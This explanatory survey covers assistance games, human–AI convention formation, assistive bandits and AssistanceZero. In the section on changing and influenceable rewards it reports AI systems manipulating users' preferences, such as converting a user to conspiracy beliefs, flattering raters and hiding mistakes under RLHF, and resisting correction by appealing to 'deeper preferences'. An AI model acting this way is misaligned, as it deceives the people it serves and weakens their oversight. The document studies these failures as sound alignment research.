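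The agent also has to see the reward after every round, which the standard CIRL game doesn't allow. To provide this, a manager would have to score each section honestly, including those she barely looked at. People press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but not after every action.

The researchers also prove that learning can fail if an opponent chooses the goals in response to what the players do. Suppose there are three goals and two signals that have no other use. A fixed pair of policies can serve the two most common goals, so it succeeds in at least two thirds of the rounds. But an opponent who has watched the players can always pick a goal that they will get right at most half the time. Their expected success rate is therefore at least 1/6 below that of the best fixed pair, however long they play. The same argument works against the 63% benchmark only if there are at least five goals.

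A person's goals can depend on the agent's past performance, even though nobody picks their goals to defeat an assistant. For example, a manager who sees that the agent now handles costs well may start giving it legal questions. The guarantee then doesn't cover her, though she won't necessarily face the worst case.

The rounds in this model are also separate, and only what the players have learned carries over. The researchers leave open what happens in long tasks with one lasting goal, as in the manager's three drafts, and in games where the agent also has private information.

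A real person also learns how the agent behaves. Van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger (2024), in *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation*, try to account for this in a robot arm that helps someone move an object, such as a wheel, between supports. After each attempt, the robot revises its estimate of how the person likes to do the task. It then predicts how the person would respond to its latest policy and plans a new policy to suit that response.

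The prediction assumes that the human already knows the robot's latest policy. Van der Spaa and colleagues concede that this overestimates her knowledge. They prefer it to assuming that she expects the robot to act randomly, because under that assumption the robot could hardly learn any plan that relies on her trusting it to do its part. Their method also differs from CIRL by giving the human and the robot separate reward functions.

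### Conventions between people and language models

People readily form conventions with each other. Psychologists often study this with *tangrams*, ambiguous figures made of simple shapes. One person describes a figure, and another picks it out of a set. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), 163 pairs of people played this game and became faster at picking out the figures, especially those they had already discussed.

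Pairs of a person and a language model do much worse. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs described ten tangrams five times each, swapping roles every turn. After each turn, both partners learned whether the choice was right. The model was GPT-5, and the participants weren't told whether their partner was a person.

| Pair | Correct choices, first block | Correct choices, last block | Words per description, first and last block |
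|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20, then 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58, then 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | In between; about 30 at the end |

Pairs of people and pairs of GPT-5 agents both succeeded, so people and GPT-5 were each able to form a convention. People mostly described what a figure resembled, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 preferred to describe its geometry. When GPT-5 described figures to a person, it was no more likely to reuse words that had worked than words that had failed. In every other combination of describer and listener, success made reuse more likely.

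In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use short, human-like comparisons and to shorten them as the game went on. Pairs of a person and GPT-5 then used about as few words as human pairs did. Their accuracy improved a little but remained clearly lower than that of human pairs, so the difference in style explains only part of the failure.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, found an even larger gap when partners could talk freely. In each of four rounds, the same partner described 12 baskets in order and the other arranged them. Pairs of people improved from 80% accuracy to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85% and then fell by about 15 percentage points per round. Some people asked clarifying questions at first and then gave up.

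GPT-5.2 sometimes began to describe the baskets in the wrong order, so that decline isn't purely a failure to agree on names. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also got worse, from 92% to 77%, whereas Jones and colleagues' pairs of GPT-5 had improved. Zeng and colleagues had turned off the model's reasoning to keep its replies quick, and the tasks differed in other ways, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

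The follow-up tests also paired different models. One combination of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 started at 25% and finished at 8%. Each combination had at most two runs, so the exact figures are unreliable. They are still consistent with the idea that two copies of a model do well at first because they describe things in similar ways.

Training can teach a model to shorten its messages over repeated interactions with a person. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had a model write several descriptions of the same picture for a simulated listener. They then trained it to prefer the shortest description the listener understood over longer or misunderstood ones. Over repeated games with photographs, the trained model's messages to human listeners became up to 41% shorter, while the listeners' success rose by about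 15%.

The model had to be trained for both success and brevity. When trained only for success, it used slightly longer messages as the game went on, and when trained only for brevity, it was harder to understand. This fits the assistance game, in which the reward should include the effort that a long message requires of the human. However, in Vaduguru and colleagues' games the model always spoke and the person always listened, so the results don't show that the model could pick up a convention that a person proposed. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) also improved models' use of conventions, by training them on natural human conversations.

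People and models can build a vocabulary together when neither has old habits to give up. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) taught 15 people and a Llama 3 model the same invented words, such as "watopo", for coloured shapes. Each person then played a guessing game with the model in which either could change the words. The pairs came to communicate reliably, and their vocabularies were more like those of human pairs than those of model pairs. The model had help it would often lack elsewhere, since it started with the same words as its partner and its prompt recorded whether the last attempt with each shape had succeeded.

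Even a pair that communicates reliably may not agree on what its signals mean. *Successful Misunderstandings* studies artificial agents that learn to coordinate from separate environments, and measures how similarly they interpret signals. The manager may use a star for "this is off the point" while her agent takes it to mean "this is too long". If the irrelevant sections are also the long ones, the agent will cut the right sections and neither will notice the difference. But when she stars an irrelevant two-line paragraph, the agent will leave it in.

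## When the human is also finding out what they want

A person who works with an agent for a while learns how it behaves, as the manager does when she finds out what it does after a star. She may also get better at the task, and she may find out what she wants. Standard CIRL leaves out nearly all of this learning because it assumes that she has the knowledge from the start:

| What the human may learn | In the office example | In standard CIRL |
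|---|---|---|
| What she wants | She sees a cost table and finds that she likes it | She knows θ before the first move |
| How to do the task | She learns to write a clear summary | She knows how each action changes the state |
| How the agent behaves | She learns what it does after a star | She knows its policy and works out its belief as the game goes on |

The same behaviour can have different causes. If a manager stops asking for charts, she may have found that she dislikes them, that she is slow at reading them, or that the agent draws them badly. The agent should drop the charts in the first case, explain them in the second and draw better ones in the third.

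### Learning how to do the task

An agent can sometimes learn more from a beginner than from an expert. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example with two buttons, one of which usually produces an apple and the other a banana. If the machine is instead so unreliable that each button produces either fruit half the time, an expert knows that her choice makes no difference, so it doesn't reveal which fruit she likes. But a beginner who gets a banana and presses the same button again probably likes bananas, and one who changes buttons probably wanted an apple.

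But the agent has to treat the person as a beginner. In a simulated grid world with 25 possible rewards, an agent that treated a learner as an expert gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. An agent that allowed for learning usually did much better, even if its model of how the person learned was somewhat wrong. The mistake did the most damage in the earliest demonstrations, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record them. When the simulated people made few random errors, the agent learned more from experts than from beginners.

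An agent can also help someone learn a skill, but too much help may leave her unable to manage alone. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue that an assistance game is the wrong model for this because it gives both players the same reward. In their model, the learner's reward depends on how well she does now, with help, while the coach's depends on how well she would do if it stopped helping. The coach therefore sometimes lets her fail. In a test with 33 people flying a simulated racing drone, lap times fell by 27.9% on average after 40 minutes of practice with this coach, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% with two other coaching methods.

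The results are good evidence for letting learners fail, but they don't rule out a shared reward. If the learner wants to fly well alone, the shared reward can include her later flights without help, which gives both players a reason to value practice. Separate rewards make more sense when she relies on the coach for a faster lap today without considering how this affects her skill.

### Learning a preference by trying the options

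The robot that made morning drinks could learn by waiting a day because the person already knew whether she preferred tea or coffee. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a person who doesn't know yet. A *multi-armed bandit* is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards she has to discover by trying them. The name comes from slot machines, once called one-armed bandits. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

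1. The human suggests an option, based on the rewards she has received so far.
2. The agent sees her suggestion and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The human sees what the agent picked and receives the reward. The agent doesn't see the reward.

θ now stands for how rewarding each option is. It stays the same throughout, as in CIRL, but neither player knows it at first. The human learns about it from the rewards, and the agent learns about it only from her suggestions.

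Suppose the manager can have her weekly sales figures as a table or a chart and has never used either. Suppose also that a table is worth 6 to her, and a chart is equally likely to be worth 9 or 3. She plans to try each once and then keep the better one. She tosses a coin to decide which to try first and asks for a table.

An agent that assumes she already knows whether she prefers tables or charts might expect her to ask for her favourite 90% of the time. When she first asks for a table, the agent raises its probability that she prefers tables from 50% to 90%. It should have stayed at 50%, because the coin that decided her request was just as likely to land on "table" if she was going to prefer charts. Her request for a chart in the second week won't reveal a preference either, so her third request will be the first that does.

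If the agent acts on its mistake and sends a table every week to save her the trouble of asking, she never sees a chart. Over ten weeks, the figures are worth:

| | If a chart is worth 9 | If a chart is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a table every week | 60 | 60 |
| The agent lets her try both | 87 | 57 |

Letting her experiment loses 3 if charts turn out worse and gains 27 if they turn out better. If she hadn't thought of charts, the agent would do well to send her one without being asked.

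### When help succeeds

An agent can easily help someone who knows what she wants, even if she often makes mistakes. Chan and colleagues prove that if the agent simply picks the option she has suggested most often, the total expected loss stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds they play. If she suggests the better of two options 80% of the time and it is worth 0.5 more than the other, that limit is 2.5. If she still has to learn which option is better, the loss keeps growing, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The agent can't prevent this growth, because it knows no more about the rewards than she does.

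A more modest aim is for the average loss per round to fall to zero. An agent can achieve this if the human suggests the option with the best average to date more often than any other option. The agent never stops trying every option, but it does so less and less often, and the rest of the time it picks her most frequent suggestion. The trials give her an accurate idea of each option, and following her most frequent suggestion filters out her mistakes.

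The trials are essential. Suppose one option has a known value and the other is unknown but better, and the human always suggests whichever has done best so far. If her first tries of the unknown option go badly, she will suggest the known one. An agent that only follows her most frequent suggestion will eventually choose the known one too, and then neither of them will try the better option again. She could have got stuck in the same way alone, but an agent that kept experimenting would have discovered that the unknown option was better.

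### Why a better learner can be harder to help

Suppose each option either succeeds, with a reward of 1, or fails, with a reward of 0. A person who follows the rule *win-stay, lose-shift* repeats an option after a success and switches to another at random after a failure. On her own, she does poorly because she abandons even the best option every time it fails.

She can do as well as an ideal learner if the agent knows her rule. After the agent picks an option, she suggests the same one if it succeeded and a different one if it failed. The agent can therefore infer every reward from her suggestions and, instead of following them, run the best known bandit strategy itself.

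Chan and colleagues also prove that the agent can't choose well unless the human's suggestions carry enough information about which option is best. If there are 16 options and the agent picks a wrong one at most 10% of the time, the suggestions must carry at least 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 bits of this information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A person can be good at finding the best option and still make choices that reveal little to an observer.

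To test these results, they simulated games with four options and 50 rounds. Each option had its own chance of success, drawn at random between 0 and 1. They trained a neural network to act as the agent for each kind of human and compared the total reward with what the human earned alone:

| How the simulated human chooses | Change if the agent models her learning correctly | Change if the agent assumes she already knows the best option |
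|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Favours options that might turn out very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Picks each option as often as she thinks it likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Near-ideal strategy for learning alone | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The person who followed win-stay, lose-shift gained the most. Her regret with the agent was 3.5, which implies about 7.25 without it. The near-ideal learner's regret alone was 3.2. Across 12 variants of these strategies, the pair's regret was lower when the person's early suggestions revealed more about the best option (a correlation of −0.82). The near-ideal learner did slightly worse with the agent than alone because the agent was imperfectly trained. An agent that copied her every suggestion would have done as well as she did alone.

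In four of the five cases, an agent that ignored the fact that the human was still learning was worse than no agent. For three of the five strategies, its estimate of the rewards was also worse after it had watched five choices than at the start.

An agent with the wrong model of how someone learns can fail too. An agent trained for the near-ideal learner made four of the five kinds of learner worse off. But an agent trained for a learner who usually picks the option with the best average so far helped all four imperfect kinds. Designers may therefore not need an exact model of each user.

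In another version, the agent moved first and could either pick an option or let the human pick. The trained agent typically tried all the options first so that the human could experience them, then watched what she chose, and finally picked that option itself. When the human knew the rewards from the start, the agent skipped the first stage.

Lawrence Chan, the paper's first author, later assessed it in *summarizing and reviewing my earliest ml research paper*. He considers the main result to be that an agent can keep a person from learning her own preferences if it ignores that she is learning. He finds it obvious that an informative partner can be better than a skilled one, though the paper called this surprising. He also worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting, and says that a test with real people, even in a toy problem, would have made the paper much stronger. The paper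 also didn't show how to build human learning into a practical algorithm, since it left that work to the neural network.

These criticisms are fair, although the obvious result may have more practical value than he allows. It suggests that an agent should ask a new user whether the last draft worked, which she can report reliably, before asking which kind she prefers.

### When the agent can change the goal

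In the bandit model, the manager's liking for charts was fixed before she saw one. Preferences can also change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* allows for this, but assumes that the human always knows the current goal and that the agent can't affect it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the second restriction in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, θ can change at every step, and the agent's action helps determine how. θ covers anything in the person's mind that affects how she judges an outcome, including her beliefs and moods.

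In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because a person without worries is easier to satisfy than one who is trying to change her habits. Alice ends up content, but she might have been horrified had she known at the start that this would happen.

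Another example has numbers. A recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. As he is now, he rates seeing them at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a believer, who rates each further one at +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, and each moment counts as Bob judges it at the time, then showing him conspiracy theories for n steps is worth:

−100 + 100 × (n − 1)

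This is above zero from the third step on, and it reaches 800 after ten steps. By Bob's original preferences, those ten steps are worth −1,000. The system scored well by replacing his preferences with ones it could satisfy more easily.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person whose preferences can switch once, permanently. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the switch than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the switch. Making the system short-sighted prevents some of this influence but encourages other kinds. For example, clickbait pleases people at first but loses their trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it.

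### Which version of the person should count

If Bob before and Bob after disagree, someone has to decide whose judgement the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The agent gains by making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | The agent may change her in any way that wins her approval afterwards |
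| The person at the start | The agent may hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| The person she would have become without the agent | The agent can't help her do better than that, and may still influence her |
| The person at each moment, if the agent leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | Often the agent can only do nothing |
| The person now, one step ahead | The agent is less capable and may still use clickbait |
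| One version chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose it, and serving it may still change her |
| Every version she could become, none of which may end up worse off than without the agent | Often the agent can only do nothing |

They argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise engagement over time resemble the first row, and that RLHF as developers usually apply it to language models resembles the second. People judge a model's answer after reading it, so the model can gain by flattering them or hiding its mistakes.

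An agent that serves a person's initial preferences can still have reason to influence her, although this approach looks safest because the agent seems to have nothing to gain from changing her. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep him a believer and draw him back in if he begins to doubt. The agent can also change someone by giving him what he asked for. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he hates it once he becomes one. An agent that serves his original ambition will encourage him to write and then keep him writing, although he now rates every day of it at −10.

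Standard CIRL has a single θ, so a designer who applies it to Alice, Bob or Derek must decide which version of the person θ describes. Carroll and colleagues doubt that one answer is right in every case. Their small examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often. The agent in these examples also knows all of a person's possible preferences and what would change them, which makes the problem easier than it is in practice. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of which version's wishes count when someone changes.

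### Whether θ can stand for something deeper

A fixed θ is easier to defend if it describes a person's underlying wants rather than her passing wishes. It can still allow for wishes that depend on the situation, because the state can record whether someone has just eaten or who will read a report. If the manager loses interest in a site when she learns the rent, her beliefs have changed, but what she wants from an office may not have.

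Carroll and colleagues support this defence by proving that once someone has decided how to judge a whole course of events, including any changes in the person, a fixed reward can express that judgement if the state records everything that has happened. So θ could include Bob's wish not to be turned into a believer. An agent that optimised for this θ would gain nothing by converting him, and it would discount his later enthusiasm because the agent had caused it.

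However, the proof can turn any of the eight answers into a fixed reward but gives no reason to prefer one of them, and choosing one is the hard decision. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that an agent could learn a person's deeper preferences, even if she had them. To infer them from her ordinary choices, it would need an accurate model of the mistakes she makes. An agent that assumes a bad chess player makes no mistakes may conclude that he wants to lose, and behaviour alone isn't enough, in general, to separate what people want from the errors they make in pursuing it. Alternatively, the agent could rely on what she would say if she were fully informed, calm and impartial, but no real person is ever in that condition. A person may also have no single set of deeper preferences, in which case nothing would settle a disagreement between Derek before and Derek after.

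A fixed θ is a reasonable simplification when the agent writes three drafts of a report in one morning, because the manager's taste in length will hardly change and the agent has little chance to change it. It is much harder to justify for an assistant that talks to someone about her health or her politics for years, because its earlier advice has shaped the corrections it learns from.

An agent that appeals to a person's deeper preferences can also be harder to correct, as the overconfident agent was with the off switch. If the agent is sure what Alice wants deep down, it can treat both her request for fast food and her objection to its refusal as passing impulses.

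### Helping someone form a goal

If the human already has a goal, an agent can often find it by asking. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tests language models on this problem. In one task, a person already wants three things to be true of a set of blocks, the agent knows of only one, and the model has to identify the other two. The models had mixed success.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks at people who couldn't say what they want even if an agent asked. In its example, a user wants a personal essay with a "unique tone" but can't say what that tone is. She finds an emotional draft too much and a cooler one too distant. After several more turns, she realises she wants an essay that reveals something personal in a restrained way.

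Researchers built a simulated user whose wishes form a tree, from general to specific. She might begin with "a poem about an animal", which narrows to "a pet" and then "a cat". She can mention only the wishes she has discovered. If she has got only as far as "a pet", asking "What kind of pet?" doesn't help, because she doesn't know. Asking whether she would like a cat, or showing her a poem about one, reveals the next wish to her. Several near misses can also reveal it, since people learn what they want partly by seeing what they don't want.

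Kim and colleagues trained two small language models by giving them one point for each newly discovered wish and taking away up to one point for an overlong reply. The trained models discovered about 10% more of the simulated users' wishes than the best alternatives did, in conversations that were 32% shorter.

Telling a model to help users discover what they want, without training it, had mixed results. Llama mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and its discovery score for drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen offered concrete options, and its score for creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. CollabLLM, which other researchers trained in 2025 to ask follow-up questions, did poorly for the same reason as Llama.

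The advantage of showing options is partly built into this test, because the researchers designed the simulated users to learn from seeing them. A study with 75 people gives more independent support. Participants who did writing tasks with the trained model were more satisfied and finished sooner than those who used other models.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their users never abandon a wish, and that the agent can only bring out leanings the user already has. A real person may have no leaning and adopt the first thing she sees. The manager who keeps the cost table may have discovered that she likes tables, or the agent may have made her like them by showing her one. She would be satisfied either way, so the agent can't tell from her satisfaction which happened.

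## Solving the game when there are very many possible goals

Even when a person knows exactly what she wants, her goal could be any of a huge number of things. Malik and colleagues solved cooking games with up to six recipes, and the block-building example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* has two shapes. But an agent that helps with reports or buildings can't list every possible result, let alone plan for each one. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to act as the agent, though the resulting policy is not guaranteed to be optimal.

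### Two networks that learn together

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, tried this on a small scale. Two players had ten moves to collect objects of two kinds on a 5 × 5 grid. The pair gained 1 point for each object of the right kind and lost 1 for each of the wrong kind, but only one player, the *principal*, knew which kind was right. Both players were neural networks that learned by playing with each other, and they could communicate only by moving. After training, a person could take the principal's place.

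The assistant learned to watch the principal, without being programmed to, because the shared score was higher when it knew what to collect. The pair scored 4.6 on average, compared with 4.0 for a principal trained to play alone and 4.9 for a pair in which both players knew the target. When every move by the principal carried a penalty of 0.4 points, the assistant earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points, and it could identify the target even from the principal's failure to move.

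The assistant also came to ask something like a question. In a tiny L-shaped grid with one object, each player could see only the neighbouring squares, and the assistant knew the target in half of the games. When it didn't, it asked by moving to where the principal could see it. The principal then went to look at the object and took one more step towards it only if the players should collect it. Waiting for the question made sense for the principal because moving lowered the score and the assistant might already know the target.

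In another version, ten people each played 20 games alone and 20 with a trained assistant. They averaged 3.8 points alone and 4.2 with the assistant, a significant gain, but the assistant had reached 4.6 with its artificial partner. In 12% of the games with people, it collected the wrong kind of fruit throughout. Without those games, the average rose to 4.7, so the assistant had trouble inferring people's goals but worked well with them once it had inferred the right goal.

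The two networks had apparently settled on conventions that people didn't share. In one experiment, the players tended to start every game in the same direction, but that direction differed between training runs. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with many partners.

### A house only the human can see

In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues instead build a model of how people act, keep it fixed, and look for the agent's best response to it. This turns the game into a POMDP, but one with far too many hidden states for exact methods to solve.

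The test is based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. Only the human sees a blueprint of the house. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each holds one of ten block types, including air. At every step a player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing, which gives over 20,000 possible actions, although most are unavailable at any moment. θ is the finished house, and it has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values. An action earns 1 point if it brings the building one block closer to the blueprint and loses 1 point if it moves the building one block further away.

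The blueprints are houses that people built for an earlier study, not random arrangements of blocks, so the task is easier than one might expect from the number of goals. The assistant can also help before it has identified the whole house. If the human outlines a foundation, the assistant can dig it out without knowing what will stand on it.

It still matters when the helper guesses the goal. *MindZero* (2026), which tests helpers in a simpler block-assembly task, notes that a late guess leaves little to help with, while an early wrong guess can set the task back a lot because the helper works towards the wrong goal until it revises its guess.

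### Why trial and error was not enough

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used *model-free* method. It plays many games and makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely, without planning ahead. They tested each assistant with a simulated human on 1,000 houses that were not in the training set:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
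|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The margins of error are about 1 percentage point for completion, 3 blocks for the human's work and at most 1.5 points for the assistant's share, so the differences between AssistanceZero and PPO are clear.

PPO probably failed because the reward was a poor guide to what the assistant should do. The reward depends on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about a hidden house is sometimes wrong. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were mistakes, so it learned to build little or nothing.

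The best version of PPO avoided this problem partly by rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous. An assistant that gets no reward for the human's work may get more reward by preventing her from placing blocks and placing them itself.

### How AssistanceZero plans

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero needs to know what each move leads to and what it is worth. In the building game, the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on a house the assistant can't see, so a neural network has to predict both. From the history of the game, the network produces four outputs:

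- how promising each of the assistant's actions looks
- how much reward the rest of the game is likely to bring
- how likely each block type is at each position in the finished house
- how likely the human is to take each possible action next

The third output is the assistant's belief about θ. It consists of ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions, or 11,000 in total, whereas a separate probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses would be unmanageable. The expected reward for placing or breaking a block depends only on what belongs in that position, so it can be calculated from that position's ten probabilities. Separate probabilities for each position can't represent dependencies between positions, such as a wall being either all stone or all wood. The network has to account for these dependencies when it revises its predictions after the next move.

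Before it acts, the assistant uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many short continuations of the game:

1. It chooses an action for itself.
2. It draws an action for the human from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the new state and the expected reward, and repeats the first two steps from there.
4. When it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, the network estimates the value of the rest of the game, and the search uses this estimate to update the value of every action that led there.

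In the first step, the search picks the action a with the highest score:

Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

Q(h, a) is the average value of a in the simulations so far, given the history h. π(a | h) is the network's estimate of how promising a is, N(h) is the number of simulated choices made after h, and N(h, a) is how many of them were a. The second term is large for promising actions that the search has rarely tried, and c sets the weight of this term. After 100 simulations in training, or 20 when it plays in real time, the assistant favours the action it has tried most often in the simulations.

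The network learns from simulated games in which the training program knows the blueprint. The program adjusts the network to give higher probabilities to the blocks that were in the house. This pushes the network's predictions towards the belief Bayes' rule would give, with the training houses as the prior and the simulated human's behaviour as the likelihood. The network never explicitly calculates the prior or the likelihood.

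The assistant performed just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned the search off after training and let the network choose each action directly. The search therefore helped train the network, and the advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play. The assistant also needed memory. In a smaller test, an assistant whose network couldn't remember earlier moves did no useful building.

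### From one broken block to a new plan

In a video on the *AssistanceZero* project page, the assistant has built the stone walls of a house one block too high. The human breaks a single block in the top row, and the assistant helps break the rest.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the network at first assigns each position in the top row a 90% chance of being stone in the finished house and a 10% chance of being air. Breaking a block there earns the assistant 1 point if the position should be air and loses it 1 point if the position should be stone. The expected reward is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the assistant leaves the wall alone.

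When the human breaks one block, her action becomes part of the history, and the network makes new predictions. The simulated humans in training rarely broke a correct block, so the goal almost certainly has air at that position. Walls in the training houses tend to have level tops, so the predictions for the rest of the row change too. If each of those positions now has an 85% chance of being air, breaking a block there has an expected reward of 0.85 − 0.15 = +0.7.

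The search then compares breaking those blocks with other work, such as continuing the roof. It also accounts for what the human will probably do. If she is likely to break the next block along, the assistant may do better to start at the other end of the wall. If the assistant removes a few blocks and she doesn't replace them, the network has further evidence that the wall was too high.

The assistant learned from simulated games what a correction usually implies. Nobody programmed it to infer from one removed block that the human doesn't want the whole row. The robot arm that learned from pushes, by contrast, applied a fixed formula to a few known features. Learning from games makes the assistant more flexible, but its network could draw the wrong conclusion if the human removed the block to make a window.

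### Where the simulated human comes from

Training took about eight million steps of play, far more than any person could provide, so it relied on a simulated human, whose quality matters a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human. Two learned to build as well as possible from rewards alone, and three imitated recordings of people. The other three combined imitation with tree search to choose actions that were both effective and typical of people. The recordings covered only 18 games by five people, and in half of the games an experienced player acted as the assistant.

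The table shows the two reward-based models and the best model of each of the other kinds:

| Model of the human | Error in predicting people who build alone (lower is better) | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Rewards only, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

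The reward-based models built much too fast and predicted people badly. The imitation models predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, probably because their small errors accumulated. Imitation with search came close to people on both measures, and overall it produced the assistants that worked best with other models of the human.

Assistants trained with the two reward-based human models did worst. One of these models was approximately Boltzmann-rational, as much of the theory of assistance games assumes people are. That assumption may be adequate when a person has three or four options, but it failed here, where she has thousands and each game lasts up to 1,500 steps.

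### The comparison with imitation and the human study

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learned by imitation. The first resembled code autocompletion. It learned to predict the human's actions from 10,000 simulated games without seeing the blueprint, and it acted when it was confident of what she would do next. The second started from that network and then learned to imitate the experienced human assistant. Developers of language models usually do this second step, called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), before RLHF.

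With the chosen simulated human, the two imitators built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26.0% (± 3.3). AssistanceZero also cut the number of blocks the human had to place or break from 245 to 179, while the imitators cut it to about 240.

SFT was at a disadvantage, though. It had only nine games of expert help to imitate, far fewer demonstrations than language models learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise for millions of steps with an exact reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of settings for SFT, but tuning can't make up for so few examples.

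Sixteen people then took part in a study. After a practice round, each built the same house four times: alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. The order varied to balance the effect of practice, and participants didn't know which assistant they had. They rated each one's helpfulness from 1 to 5, with these averages and 90% confidence intervals:

| Assistant | Helpfulness |
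|---|---|
| SFT | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). Several were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant broke a number of others.

This is good evidence that the assistant helps people it didn't train with, but the study is small, and a one-sided test at 5% is a fairly lenient standard. The block count also leaves out the effort of walking around and watching the assistant. An expert human who also couldn't see the blueprint was clearly more helpful, so AssistanceZero didn't infer all it could have from people's behaviour.

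### What a house leaves out

In the building game, the prior and the test houses come from the same collection of real houses, so the test houses are new to the assistant but similar to many it was trained on. A bridge would be unlike anything in its training data. The network could represent one, since any arrangement of blocks is a possible value of θ, but it would probably keep predicting walls and a roof.

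A report is harder to divide into parts than a house. Each block is right or wrong regardless of how much of the rest of the house has been built, so the assistant gets an exact reward for each one, but whether a paragraph is good can depend on the paragraphs around it. Mistakes in the game are also easy to undo, because anyone can break a misplaced block in one step, whereas nobody can unsend an email to a landlord.

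The participants also had a blueprint in front of them, so they knew θ as completely as standard CIRL assumes, and θ never changed. The study therefore doesn't show how the method would work with a manager who discovers that she likes cost tables when she sees one.

### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train a language model in the same way. Messages would replace building actions, and a large set of written task descriptions would replace the houses. One language model would play the human and see the task description, which would be hidden from the assistant. At the end, another model would judge whether the assistant had done the task.

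Researchers have since trained assistants in much this way. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated user a goal taken from a real conversation and showed that goal to the judges but not to the assistant. They trained otherwise identical assistants with different simulated users, then asked 283 people to compare the results. An assistant trained with a language model told only to act like a user won 50.6% (± 4.2) of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so people detected no benefit from the training. An assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58.1% (± 3.8).

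The Minecraft results are consistent with this, since the assistants whose simulated partner had learned only from rewards did worst, but Laidlaw and colleagues compared the training partners only in simulation. Suh and colleagues found that a larger simulator helped when it was trained on real messages, but not when it was a role-playing model. On a separate set of tasks, the choice of simulator mattered most in creative writing and editing, and made no significant difference in mathematics and coding. So the model of the human is likely to matter more in open-ended work than in tasks with a correct answer.

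The goals remain a weak point. Suh and colleagues had a language model read what each user had written and summarise what the user wanted. Such summaries will tend to miss the requirements that people never mention, which are the ones an assistant most needs to learn to discover.

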